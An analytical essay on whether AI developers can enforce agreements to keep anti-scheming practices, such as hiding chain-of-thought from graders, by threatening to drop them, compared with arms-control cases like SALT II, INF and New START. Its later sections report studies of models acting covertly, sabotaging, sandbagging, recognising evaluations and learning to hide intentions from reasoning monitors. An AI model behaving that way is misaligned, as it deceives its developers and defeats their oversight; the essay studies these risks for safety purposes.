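# Why threatening to abandon safety practices is a weak punishment among AI developers

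## What would it mean to punish a rival by dropping a safety practice?

The companies that build the most capable AI models compete for the same customers, investors and researchers, and they largely decide for themselves how much care to take in training. They could try to maintain the more expensive safety practices by agreement, with each company promising to follow a practice for as long as its rivals do. If one company breaks the agreement, the most obvious response is for the others to stop complying too. Arms control has long relied on this response, because a state whose rival rearms can rearm in turn and recover its position. An AI developer that drops a safety practice may also recover some of its competitive position, but it ends up with models that it has more reason to fear. That might make the threat worthless, and it might also mean that developers need the threat less than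 states do.

### Scheming and the practices against it

The practices at issue target scheming, in which an AI model pretends to share its developer's aims while covertly pursuing others. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study of incidents outside the laboratory, calls this covert misalignment, meaning that a system's goals differ from the intentions or interests of the people who develop or deploy it, and that it conceals its activities, objectives or capabilities from human oversight. A model that openly ignores its instructions is therefore misaligned but not scheming. *SchemeArena* (2026), a set of stress tests for AI agents, uses a narrower definition that also requires the agent to be pursuing a long-term goal of protecting itself or gaining power. The wider definition fits better here because a developer has reason to worry about any aim that its model hides.

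*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which compares research on scheming with earlier attempts to teach apes language, divides the claim that AI systems scheme into three parts: they have goals that diverge from those of humans, they tend to pursue these goals on their own, and they know of the divergence and use subterfuge to hide it. Researchers have seen scheming in controlled settings after giving a model a misaligned goal, and *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025) also cites preliminary evidence of it in models that nobody had given such a goal.

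An anti-scheming practice is a training choice that sacrifices some speed, money or capability to try to make a model's scheming less likely or easier to notice. The definition includes the sacrifice because developers would hardly need an agreement to adopt a practice without one.

### The example: keeping graders away from a model's reasoning

One such practice is keeping a model's written reasoning out of the reward signal during reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes whatever scored well more likely. The reward signal is that score, and the grader is the program or second model that computes it. The written reasoning, or chain of thought, is the text in which many current models work through a problem before they act or answer. A developer that follows the practice gives the grader the model's final action or answer, but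 not the reasoning that led to it.

Hiding a model's reasoning from the grader during training helps keep that reasoning useful for monitoring. If the grader reads the reasoning and deducts marks for lines such as "Let's hack", the model can avoid the deduction equally well by giving up the hack or by leaving out the line and hacking anyway. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) explain in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a paper with co-authors at several competing developers, that when the grader sees only results, training shapes the reasoning indirectly, through its usefulness in reaching a good answer. The reasoning may therefore still contain things that training discourages in the answer itself, including an intention to misbehave. A monitor, which is an automated system that reads the reasoning and flags anything suspicious, can then detect that intention.

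The practice does little to change a model's goals, but it counts as an anti-scheming practice because it makes scheming harder to hide. How much it protects a developer is less clear, and Korbak and colleagues themselves call the method imperfect and possibly fragile.

Developers already discuss a norm against rewarding models for how their chains of thought look. The Frontier Model Forum's *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), a brief from the industry's safety body, advises developers to avoid training chains of thought to "look nice", all else equal. OpenAI's training guidelines, published in September 2026 as *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, include the rule that automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Both documents are recommendations rather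 than agreements with rivals.

### What the practice costs

Part of the burden is engineering. A developer trains a model in many separate environments, and someone has to check that none of them passes the model's reasoning to the grader. This seems to take little work. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a critique from an AI safety research group, guesses that a couple of person-weeks would have been enough to set up a process that caught most such errors at Anthropic. The guess comes from outsiders, who label it as speculation.

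The larger drawback is probably what the developer gives up. Process supervision, which grades a model's reasoning as well as its result, can push the model to reason more briefly or in valid steps, and can help train it on tasks whose results are hard to evaluate. A developer that has promised to keep the reasoning away from the grader cannot use it. The Frontier Model Forum gives a related example of a developer that might decline an algorithmic change because it would make a model slightly more capable but its reasoning much less legible. The promise may even make models less safe. Korbak and colleagues think some forms of grading the reasoning might make a model much better aligned, although they are far from sure, and they warn that an unconditional promise to leave the reasoning alone could rule such methods out.

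Hiding reasoning may also delay releases. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledges that the company's newer safety requirements, which include safety cases and stronger evidence of aligned behaviour during training, slow its releases. Those requirements cover far more than hiding reasoning, so the delay from that practice alone must be smaller, and nobody seems to have published a figure for it.

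### Promising only if rivals promise too

Even a small burden can put a developer at a disadvantage if its rivals don't share it. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) describes how every week that a company holds back its models lets rivals release something better and win over customers, investors and the best researchers, so no company wants to go first. More than a thousand employees of AI companies said much the same in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a public statement that describes each company as under intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally. Both texts concern the pace of AI development as a whole. A single training practice raises the same problem on a smaller scale, perhaps small enough that some developers would simply accept the disadvantage.

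In OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Jack Clark concluded that developers are more likely to take precautions if they are confident that their competitors will do the same. A developer can apply this idea by making a conditional commitment, which is a pledge to follow a practice as long as named rivals follow it too.

Punishing a rival by dropping a safety practice differs from the "if-then commitments" already part of AI governance, which Holden Karnofsky described in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy research institute. In those commitments, the "if" is something a model can do. In his main example, a developer tests whether its model could advise a malicious actor well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. If it could, the developer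 may deploy the model only where a determined user would reliably fail to extract the advice, and may store it only where theft is highly unlikely. A developer that cannot meet those conditions should not deploy or even keep the model.

A capability trigger adds duties as a developer's models become more dangerous, whatever its rivals do, while a conditional commitment releases the developer from a duty when a rival stops performing it. A developer can check whether a capability trigger has been met by testing its own models, though the tests are difficult to design and interpret. Checking whether a conditional commitment still applies requires finding out how another company trains its models.

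### Two developers

Suppose developers A and B sell competing models, and each promises to keep its graders from seeing its models' reasoning for as long as the other does. Both keep the promise for half a year. Then B's researchers discover that on long tasks whose results are hard to check, a grader that also reads the reasoning produces a noticeably better model. B starts using such a grader and tells nobody. Its next release does well, and some of A's customers leave. A few months later, an engineer who has moved from B to A mentions the change.

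B has defected, meaning it dropped the agreed practice while A kept it. A can go on as before and accept the loss of customers. It can retaliate in kind by dropping the same practice, which here means letting its own graders read the reasoning too. Or it can leave its own training alone and hurt B another way, such as by publishing what it knows.

A real developer could also make B's move quietly. Anthropic disclosed that it had accidentally exposed the reasoning to the reward function in about 8% of the training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. Redwood Research recounts that the same error affected two other models and went unnoticed for a long time. If a developer can overlook a lapse in its own training, a rival is unlikely to spot it from outside, and a rival that hears of it may not be able to tell a broken promise from a mistake. B could also keep to the letter of the agreement while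 its model's reasoning became unreadable for another reason. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) gives the example of a change of architecture that lets the model reason internally without writing its reasoning out. In the story, A has the advantage of knowing what B did and that B meant to do it.

### What A has to weigh

A's choice depends on four quantities. The first is the safety cost, which is what A saves by not following the practice, ignoring any change in its position relative to B. It includes the engineers' time and the revenue A would earn with a better model from customers B would never have served.

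The competitive shift is what a developer that drops the practice takes from a rival that keeps it, which in the story is the business that moved from A to B. Askell, Brundage and Clark distinguish what a company gains by cutting corners from what a company that doesn't cut them could lose, and their examples show how small both can be. A manufacturer that departs from the standard for USB connectors gains little, because its product fits hardly any devices. A manufacturer that switched to lead-free solder had little to fear from one that did not, because the European Union required lead-free solder in products sold there. A has no such protection. Customers who try B's model notice that it is better but cannot see how B graded it. The shift ends if A drops the practice too.

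Own risk is the expected harm to a developer from its own models when it drops the practice. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that whether developers lose control of a model depends partly on how carefully they train it. A developer is directly exposed to this danger because it uses its own models. OpenAI describes an internal deployment stage, before any public release, in which its employees use new models for practical work. A model that had learned to keep its aims out of its written reasoning would therefore do some of its first real work inside the company that made it.

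Finally, shared risk is the expected harm to one developer when the other drops the practice. B's models might damage systems on which A depends, or cause an accident that turns the public against all AI companies. According to OpenAI's 2019 post, after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant the whole industry created and paid for a private inspectorate, because a failure at one plant could hurt every operator. A bears this risk as soon as B defects and can't remove it by changing its own training. If A retaliates, B faces a similar risk from A's models.

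Once B has defected, the safety cost and the competitive shift give A reasons to drop the practice, while own risk gives A a reason to keep it. If A retaliated, B would lose its lead and have to live alongside a more dangerous A.

### Whether B should believe it

Before B defects, A wants B to expect retaliation and loses almost nothing by threatening it. Once B has defected, dropping the safety practice cannot undo the breach, so A will consider what it would gain and lose from then on. A threat is credible if the threatener would still want to carry it out after the rival has defected. A parent's threat to cancel the family holiday if her two children keep quarrelling may not be credible if she has been looking forward to the holiday for months and the children know it. Even a credible threat may not deter B, which might expect the retaliation and decide that defecting is worth it anyway.

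On one reading, A's threat to drop the safety practice is empty. The risk to A from dropping it is larger than anything A would recover, so A will keep the practice whatever B does. B can work this out in advance, which leaves the agreement without an effective penalty.

If A and B see the danger alike, and riskier models are bad enough to stop A from retaliating, they should also stop B from defecting in the first place, so the threat is hardly needed. Each developer would then mostly be promising to do what it already had reason to do. But a developer that thinks scheming is improbable will see little risk to itself in defecting, and if its rival takes scheming seriously, the rival will be less willing to retaliate in kind.

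## Why does retaliation in kind work in arms control?

A state whose rival has broken an arms treaty faces an easier choice than developer A, because the weapons it promised not to build would protect it from that rival. Suppose two states agree to keep no more than 100 missiles each, and one secretly builds another 50. The cheat gains a military advantage, which the other state can't offset with missiles of the same kind while it keeps its promise. If the other state also builds 50 more, the balance returns to roughly where it was.

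Once the victim rearms, both states have spent money on missiles and each faces more of them, so the victim is worse off than if nobody had cheated. But it is better off than if it had kept 100 missiles against the violator's 150. This makes its threat to rearm credible, so a violator should expect its advantage to be short-lived.

### Compensation and deterrence

Rearming compensates the victim of a violation by restoring its military position, even if the violator never changes course. It may also deter violations, because a state that expects its rival to match every new missile has less reason to build one, and a state that has already cheated may decide to return to the limit. A response can compensate well but deter badly, or the reverse, because compensation depends mostly on what the victim can build, while deterrence depends on how much the violator minds the response.

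The CIA's *SALT II*, a paper on verification from the agency's archive, argues that the United States needed to detect Soviet cheating early enough to react and protect itself, and that the chance of detection had to be high enough to deter a significant violation. The Heritage Foundation's *A Strategy for U.S. SALT II Compliance*, an advocacy paper from a conservative think tank, makes only the deterrence argument, warning that unconditional American compliance would give Moscow no incentive to comply.

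### SALT II: one bomber over the limit

For several years in the 1980s, the United States observed the SALT II arms treaty on much the same terms as developers A and B observed their agreement. The treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1979, capped their long-range nuclear forces. The US Senate never ratified it, but in 1982 President Ronald Reagan promised not to undercut it as long as the Soviet Union showed equal restraint.

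On 27 May 1986, Reagan withdrew his undertaking to observe the limits of the SALT II treaty. In his statement, published by the Reagan Library, he accused the Soviet Union of deploying a second new type of intercontinental missile, the SS-25, when the treaty allowed only one. He also accused it of making compliance harder to check by encrypting its telemetry, the data a missile transmits during a test flight. The Los Angeles Times' *B-52 Deployment Breaks SALT Pact* reported that on 28 November the United States put into service its 131st B-52 bomber equipped for cruise missiles, exceeding the treaty's combined limit of 1,320 for such bombers and launchers of multiple-warhead missiles.

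The United States regained the freedom to add weapons without scrapping older ones. It also considered retaliating more literally in kind by encrypting its own telemetry, and *National Security Decision Directive 227*, the classified version of the decision, asked the Pentagon for recommendations on doing so. At first, though, the US gained very little. Aleksandr Bessmertnykh, a Soviet deputy foreign minister, told reporters that one more bomber had not radically changed the strategic picture, according to a translation in JPRS's *Worldwide Report* (1987), a US government digest of foreign news. He was more worried that other limits would be abandoned next. Reagan promised not to deploy more strategic missile warheads than the Soviet Union, and he retired two old submarines on schedule because refuelling them would not have been worth the money.

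Moscow denied that it had broken the treaty. It said the SS-25 was a modernised version of an old missile, the SS-13, and that SALT II permitted the changes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Say U.S. Tries to Wreck Arms Accords*. American intelligence thought the changes were too extensive to be permitted, but Time's *Questions About Soviet Cheating* noted that the treaty defined a "new type" imprecisely and that some analysts thought the missile might be allowed as a result. The rule on encryption was also vague. According to *SALT SHAKERS*, a press article in the CIA's archive, both superpowers had wanted to keep the right to encrypt, and tighter wording would have required the US to reveal what its intelligence services could see.

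Soviet officials explained the American decision differently, telling The Christian Science Monitor in *Moscow unsurprised by US shift on SALT II* that Reagan had to choose between a treaty he disliked and weapons he had helped to commission. They were probably partly right, since Reagan's own statement called SALT II "fundamentally flawed". If a party already wants to leave an agreement, a conditional commitment gives it a respectable reason to do so, and outsiders may struggle to tell whether it is punishing a violation or doing what suits it.

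The response did not produce the compliance that Reagan had demanded. In a statement of December 1987, also in the Reagan Library, he said that the Soviet Union had still not corrected its violations. But Moscow did not carry out its own threat. It had announced in May 1986 that it would stop adhering to SALT II as soon as the United States exceeded the limits, as the Los Angeles Times' *Ending SALT Big 'Blunder'* (1986) recounted. When the United States did exceed them, Moscow said it would stay within them for the time being. It preferred to wait even though rearming would have exposed it to far less danger than a developer faces from its own models.

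Some American politicians thought their country had punished itself by deciding to abandon the SALT limits. Senator Sam Nunn argued that the decision would benefit the Soviet Union far more than the United States, because Soviet factories could produce more missiles in the near term. Senator Dale Bumpers cited a CIA estimate that by the mid-1990s the Soviet Union would have several thousand more warheads without the limits than with them. One of his aides said the Soviets had dismantled more than 500 missiles and bombers to stay within the treaty, while the United States had dismantled 48. These figures come from opponents of the decision. But *Memorandum From Robert Linhard and Sven Kraemer*, written by two of Reagan's own advisers, also acknowledged that the older SALT I agreement, which the US was abandoning at the same time, gave the country some protection by restraining Soviet heavy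 missiles.

### The INF Treaty: freedom to build a missile

Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987. It banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and the two countries eliminated 2,692 missiles under it, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdraws from INF Treaty; Missile Tests to Begin This Month*.

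The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Withdrawal from the INF Treaty* (2019) describes how the treaty ended. In 2014 the United States concluded that Russia had developed a banned cruise missile, which it later identified as the 9M729. The United States gave Russia 60 days to return to compliance in December 2018, gave notice of withdrawal in February 2019, and left the treaty on 2 August 2019.

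Esper (2019), in *Statement From Secretary of Defense Mark T. Esper on the INF Treaty*, announced that the Pentagon would now fully pursue ground-launched conventional missiles. The US regained permission to build them in August 2019, but its programmes were at an early stage because it had complied with the treaty. The Pentagon thought that it might deploy a cruise missile about 18 months after a first test, while a ballistic missile would take at least five years. Some analysts doubted that the US needed either, since it could have answered the 9M729 with missiles launched from ships or aircraft, which the treaty had never limited.

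Withdrawal also let the United States build missiles to counter China's large arsenal, which the treaty had never restricted. President Donald Trump had cited China's missiles as a reason for leaving, and NDTV's *Inf Missile Treaty* carried a report that Esper wanted to put intermediate-range missiles in Asia quickly. So part of the benefit of leaving was to offset a disadvantage that Russia's breach had not caused.

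Russia at first denied that the missile existed and later denied testing it at a banned range. It accused the United States of its own violations, including deploying missile-defence launchers in Romania that Russia feared could also fire cruise missiles. At a last meeting in January 2019, Russian diplomats reportedly offered to display the 9M729. The US refused, arguing that inspecting the missile would not show how far it could fly, and demanded that Russia destroy it.

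The American withdrawal from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty did not bring Russia back into compliance. On the day of withdrawal, Kimball (2019) warned in *Statement from Daryl G. Kimball, executive director* that it would not eliminate the missiles and could open the way to unconstrained competition. President Vladimir Putin also suspended Russia's participation and announced new missiles of the kinds the treaty had banned. He promised to deploy intermediate-range missiles only in regions where the United States did so first, which suggests that the prospect of an American response had some influence on him. However, the promise may never have covered the 9M729, and in August 2025 the Russian foreign ministry said that it no longer considered itself bound by it.

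By then the competition had returned to Germany. In 2024 the United States and Germany agreed to station American long-range missiles there, calling the plan a response to the Russian missiles in Kaliningrad, a Russian territory on the Baltic. Putin said it would trigger a missile crisis like that of the Cold War. Trump cancelled the deployment in May 2026 after a quarrel with the German chancellor over the war in Iran, The Irish Times reported in *US move on long-range missiles creates problems for Europe* (2026). Germany then agreed to buy American Tomahawk cruise missiles for itself, according to *Deutschland kauft Tomahawk-Marschflugkörper in den USA* (Bulleri, 2026).

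### New START: withholding information

In 2023 the United States responded to Russia's breach of the New START treaty without adding weapons. The treaty, in force since 2011, limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and required both to exchange data and admit inspectors. Reuters reported that on 21 February Putin said Russia would suspend its participation but did not formally withdraw. He accused the United States of seeking Russia's strategic defeat and of helping Ukraine attack Russian bomber bases that American inspectors wanted to visit. The United States replied that the suspension had no legal force and that Russia was violating the treaty.

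In March the US stopped the twice-yearly exchange of data. From 1 June it also withheld daily notifications about its missiles and launchers, telemetry from its missile tests and access for Russian inspectors, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia to Consider U.S. Arms Control Proposal*. It kept observing the limits on warheads and warning Russia of missile launches. The Arms Control Association's *Understanding the Dispute Over New START* noted that Russia had said it would keep to the limits too, so there was no established excess of weapons for the US to match.

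The U.S. State Department (2023) called these measures proportionate and reversible, and said that international law permitted them as a way to induce a state to return to compliance. They barely compensated the United States for its loss, because reducing what Russia knew about American forces did not restore what the United States had known about Russian ones. A state can rebuild a capability on its own, but it can regain a rival's openness only if the rival agrees.

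Russia did not agree. Just before the June measures, a State Department official said, Russia had "refused to change their current course on New START". It had not resumed full participation when the treaty expired in February 2026. Around that time, the Russian foreign ministry said it would keep to the numerical limits as long as the US did, according to Mail.ru's *МИД РФ заявил о готовности обсуждать с США вопрос размещения ракет*. Six months later, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that the US had turned down a Russian proposal to extend the limits. In October, the Kremlin's spokesman called the lack of a treaty "extremely dangerous", according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*.

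### What retaliation costs a state

None of these American responses ended the conduct that provoked it. But these cases provide little evidence about whether the threat of rearmament deters states beforehand, because a violation that the threat prevented would leave no dispute to study. Russia has offered to keep its warheads within the old limits while the United States does the same. The threat of American rearmament may explain that offer, but the cost of building more warheads may explain it equally well.

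Rearming also endangers the state that does it, much as abandoning safety practices endangers a developer. Extra weapons raise the chance of an accident or of a crisis escalating. They are also expensive, and the rival may win the arms race anyway. The difference from AI is therefore one of degree, but a state's extra missiles can offset some of the danger from its rival's missiles, while a developer's riskier models cannot offset the danger from a rival's models.

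### Precautions that did not depend on the rival

Some nuclear precautions resemble anti-scheming practices more closely than missile limits do. A permissive action link is a coded lock that prevents anyone without the code from arming a nuclear weapon. In June 1962 President John F. Kennedy ordered such locks for American weapons in Europe, where terrorists, a rogue officer or the soldiers of an allied country might otherwise have been able to use one. The locks protected the United States whether or not the Soviet Union fitted its own. If the Soviet Union had removed every lock from its arsenal, the United States would have had more to fear from Soviet weapons, but it would have had no reason to remove its own locks.

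Self-interest explains this case fairly well, including its exceptions. The US Navy did without such locks on its submarine missiles throughout the Cold War, partly because a submarine that could not receive the code would have been unable to fire. The Americans weighed the danger of unauthorised use against the danger of a weapon that failed when they needed it, and Soviet practice had little influence on the decision. Where the locks were fitted, they sacrificed little or no military advantage. Self-interest gives a developer less reason to keep an anti-scheming practice that makes its model noticeably worse.

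On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up an entire class of weapon, biological weapons, without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. It would stop making them, dispose of its stocks and confine its research to defence. This decision, too, was largely self-interested. The US already had nuclear weapons to deter a biological attack, its commanders could not be sure where a living agent would spread, and further American research might have shown poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. Nixon also wanted credit for a step towards disarmament while American use of herbicides and tear gas in Vietnam was drawing criticism, so his reasons were probably not purely military.

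The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which banned such weapons, and secretly expanded its own programme. In *National Security Decision Directive 260*, an internal document of February 1987, Reagan's government concluded that the Soviet Union was violating the convention by maintaining an offensive biological programme. The responses it listed included reporting to Congress, applying diplomatic pressure and taking Soviet violations into account when planning American nuclear and chemical forces and missile defence, but not resuming the production of biological weapons. Three months earlier, the same government had responded to alleged Soviet breaches of SALT II by exceeding the treaty's limits.

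Self-interest did not lead the Soviet Union to the same conclusion, although the germs were no easier to control there. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet programme who later emigrated to the United States, recalled that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon's announcement. The programme continued even after anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than 60 people.

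## How much riskier do a developer's own models become if it drops the practice?

The people running the Soviet programme knew that anthrax could kill those who made it. A developer that drops an anti-scheming practice knows less about the danger it faces, because that danger depends on aims that its model may not have and would conceal if it did. Yet the argument that A's threat is empty assumes that the added risk from A's own models is large, or at least larger than whatever A would recover by retaliating.

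Own risk includes only the harm the practice would have prevented. If the practice would not have made a model much safer, dropping it may add little to own risk, even if the model is very dangerous. Researchers have studied two practices closely enough to give some idea of how much they help: training a model directly not to act covertly, and keeping its written reasoning away from graders.

### Training models not to act covertly

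In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for scheming, published a joint study of training meant to reduce scheming. They further trained o3 and o4-mini, two reasoning models that OpenAI had already released, with deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to recall and apply written rules before it acts. According to OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), the first rule forbade covert actions and strategic deception. Others required the model to treat doubtful cases as violations, and to refuse a task and raise the problem openly if it could not comply with the rules.

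Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo explained the procedure in a talk, *Can you just train models not to scheme?* The researchers gave the model the rules and a set of tasks, and kept the attempts in which it behaved honestly and cited the rules as its reason. They then trained it to reproduce those attempts without being shown the rules. Finally, they used reinforcement learning on similar tasks and scored only the model's actions, not its reasoning. This last stage followed the practice A and B promised to keep, although training on the selected attempts had already put some pressure on the reasoning.

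The training tasks were narrow. Each had a rule that the model would have to break to finish the task, so the right response was to stop and explain. A model could have scored well by refusing everything, so the researchers mixed in almost identical tasks that it could complete honestly.

Apollo found no sign that these models pursued misaligned goals over the long term, so the study measured a simpler behaviour, covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. The tests used 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments and included kinds of misbehaviour that the training had not covered, such as sabotaging work or deliberately doing badly in an assessment. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. Staff read the model's reasoning in every flagged case and counted only those where it clearly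 intended to deceive. Hobbhahn thought a less strict count might double the figures.

On these numbers, a developer that skipped the training would have a model that acts covertly about 30 times as often. But the researchers designed the tests to make covert behaviour useful to the model, so the rates don't show how often it occurs in ordinary work. OpenAI also ran an internal test based on conversations typical of real use, in which a model might falsely claim to have fixed a user's code. There the training reduced deception only from 31.4% to 14.2%. The two tests used different methods, so the reductions are not directly comparable, and OpenAI did not fully understand why the second was smaller.

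Some serious failures remained. Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) describes cases where the model acted covertly without considering the rules, and others where it considered them but broke them anyway. Very occasionally, it invented a rule that permitted what it was about to do. Apollo concluded that the method, as studied, would not be sufficient for future models.

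### Models that recognise a test

The results are also hard to interpret because models sometimes recognise when they are being tested. After the training, the share of samples in which the model explicitly reasoned about being evaluated rose from 2.3% to 4.5% for o3 and from 0.9% to 5.5% for o4-mini. The models may have taken fewer covert actions in the evaluations because they learned to be honest when they suspect a test rather than in general, which would not protect a developer that deploys them.

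To check whether this awareness affected o3's behaviour, the researchers edited its reasoning and let it continue. When they removed remarks about being tested, covert actions rose from 13% to 24%, by Hobbhahn's figures. When they inserted such remarks into reasoning that had none, covert actions fell from 24% to 18%. So awareness of the test explains some of the improvement, though Hobbhahn thought it very unlikely to explain all of it. That seems right, since the model mentioned being tested in only about one sample in twenty after the training. However, a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

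Dropping anti-scheming training would not solve this problem. In a separate OpenAI training run that targeted only capabilities, the share of samples that mentioned an evaluation rose from 2.0% to 20.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model released soon after the study, reached 54% on Apollo's strictest measure. A developer therefore becomes less certain about its models whether or not it keeps the practice. As it becomes harder to tell what the practice achieves, it also becomes harder to tell how much risk dropping it would add.

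Later work supports the same conclusion. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) examined models that behave well for the wrong reason, such as expecting a grader to reward them. According to Apollo's summary, the paper found that the reinforcement learning used for real products increases this tendency. If so, a fall in visible misbehaviour is weaker evidence of safety than it looks.

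The study also tested an easy case, because nobody had trained or told the models to resist the anti-scheming training. A model that already had aims of its own might recognise the training and play along until it ended. If so, the practice would be least effective on such models, which are the ones a developer most needs it for.

### Letting a grader read the reasoning

A and B's agreement concerns the second practice. Korbak and colleagues gave two reasons to expect written reasoning to be informative. On hard enough tasks, current models have to write out intermediate steps to carry the results forward. On easier tasks, they don't need to write out the steps but still often tend to.

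Training probably changes a model's habits more easily than its abilities. Redwood Research guesses that penalising what a model writes mostly changes its tendency to write out reasoning when it doesn't need to, rather than its ability to do difficult reasoning without writing it down. If so, A could let its graders read the reasoning and still catch a model planning something complicated, but it would lose more of the incidental remarks that reveal what a model is inclined to do.

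OpenAI has confirmed in experiments that a model graded on its reasoning can learn to hide its misbehaviour, but most evidence from full-scale products comes from accidents. *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports that graders had seen the reasoning of several released OpenAI models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, despite the company's policy. OpenAI found no clear drop in how well monitors could read those models, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

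*A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, by the outside group Redwood Research, mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis. Its author said the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern that the news had caused him. He still tentatively gave a 3% chance that the training had taught the models to stop mentioning power-seeking aims, or had done something similarly worrying. OpenAI's measurements could miss this. If a model had mentioned such aims in one attempt in a thousand, and the grader had marked down only those attempts, the model might have learned to stop mentioning them while its average monitorability scores stayed the same.

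These accidents probably understate what A would risk by retaliating. The affected grader scored only about 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's attempts, and nobody had asked it to judge the reasoning. If A let graders read the reasoning in every attempt, more than 60 times as many attempts would be exposed, and the scores would presumably depend on the reasoning, since that was how B improved its model. However, A could reward only valid steps, rather than reasoning that looks innocent. That might do less damage, but there is little public evidence on how much less.

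### The decline that the practice did not prevent

Monitors can also become unable to follow a model's reasoning even when no grader reads it, though at the end of 2025 this seemed a distant worry. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) used 13 evaluations to measure how well a monitor could predict a model's behaviour. In almost every setting, reading the reasoning worked much better than looking only at actions and answers. Monitorability did not materially fall over two large reinforcement learning runs, but OpenAI warned that these were only two data points and that much larger runs might turn out differently.

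Nine months later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning. Astra was also better at changing its reasoning on request, which OpenAI treats as a warning sign because a model that can do this might be able to mislead a monitor. In one set of tests, reported in Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*, researchers told the models to alter their reasoning in some way. GPT-5.5 Thinking complied 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%.

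OpenAI nevertheless considers Astra the better aligned model. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. That is reassuring unless the flags depended on reading Astra's reasoning, in which case weaker monitoring might explain some of the drop. The evidence that Astra could evade OpenAI's monitors came largely from tests in which researchers told it to try. Its reasoning also still has some value as evidence. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested Astra in simulated networks, the model often acknowledged the limits of its task in writing before going beyond them.

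If OpenAI followed its own guideline and kept Astra's reasoning away from automated graders, the decline must have other causes. An OpenAI study, as reported by the business magazine Inc. Russia, attributed the loss of transparency between GPT-5 and Astra to growing capability, design choices, training methods and efforts to save computing power. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped Transformers, which run text through the same layers of the network several times before producing the next word, so the model can do more of its work without writing it down. Several safety experts told Fortune they worried less about Astra itself than about rivals copying the technique and taking it further.

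If capable models will write down less of their reasoning anyway, A has less to lose by retaliating, which would mean letting graders read what remains. But what remains might also matter more to A, because A would have few other ways to notice a hidden aim.

### What the practices cost

Few published studies measure the resources these practices require, and most of those concern related safeguards. Apollo tested whether anti-scheming training survives later training by training o4-mini further on coding exercises. The anti-scheming stage used less than 1% as much computing power as the later training. That figure excludes the work of designing the tasks and checking the results, for which six people spent several days reading chains of thought full-time.

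Monitoring a model's reasoning takes more resources than keeping graders away from it. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported OpenAI's estimate that its monitoring system adds 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it monitors. The article also mentions "significant costs and delays" to research, but those came from tighter security around training. A developer could keep graders away from the reasoning without adding the monitoring system or the tighter security.

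Developers make a third sacrifice when they choose a model whose reasoning is easier to follow. OpenAI found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can be nearly as capable as a larger model that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor. The smaller model needs more computing power to answer, and OpenAI calls this and the slight loss of capability a monitorability tax. Its experiments covered mathematics, science and coding, and it trained each model only once, so the size of the tax elsewhere is uncertain.

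None of this measures B's gain in the story, a better model on long tasks whose results are hard to check. Developers may well have such figures, but they have commercial reasons to keep them private. Redwood noted that OpenAI left the scale of its reinforcement learning out of its report for this reason. The practice's drawbacks are therefore about as uncertain as its benefit, except for the engineering work, which looks small.

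### What a short retaliation leaves behind

In November 1986 the United States could have returned to the SALT II limit by retiring one bomber. But suppose developer A lets its graders read the model's reasoning for a single training run, then restores its rule against this after developer B apologises and resumes compliance. Restoring the rule will protect A's next model without repairing the one it has just trained.

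A can undo some of the effects. It can withdraw the model from customers, or return to a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved earlier in training, and lose the work done since. If it skipped anti-scheming training, it can add that afterwards, much as OpenAI and Apollo did with models already on the market. They also trained o4-mini to sabotage a successor covertly, then gave it the usual anti-scheming training. The sabotage became much rarer, and when the model still attempted it, it tended to do so openly. But the researchers still found covert sabotage when they searched for it.

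Anti-scheming training may be less reliable if a developer delays it. Hobbhahn worries that models that easily recognise tests before the training starts may just learn which answers it rewards. If a developer postpones the training while its models become more capable, its test results may make the models look safer than they are.

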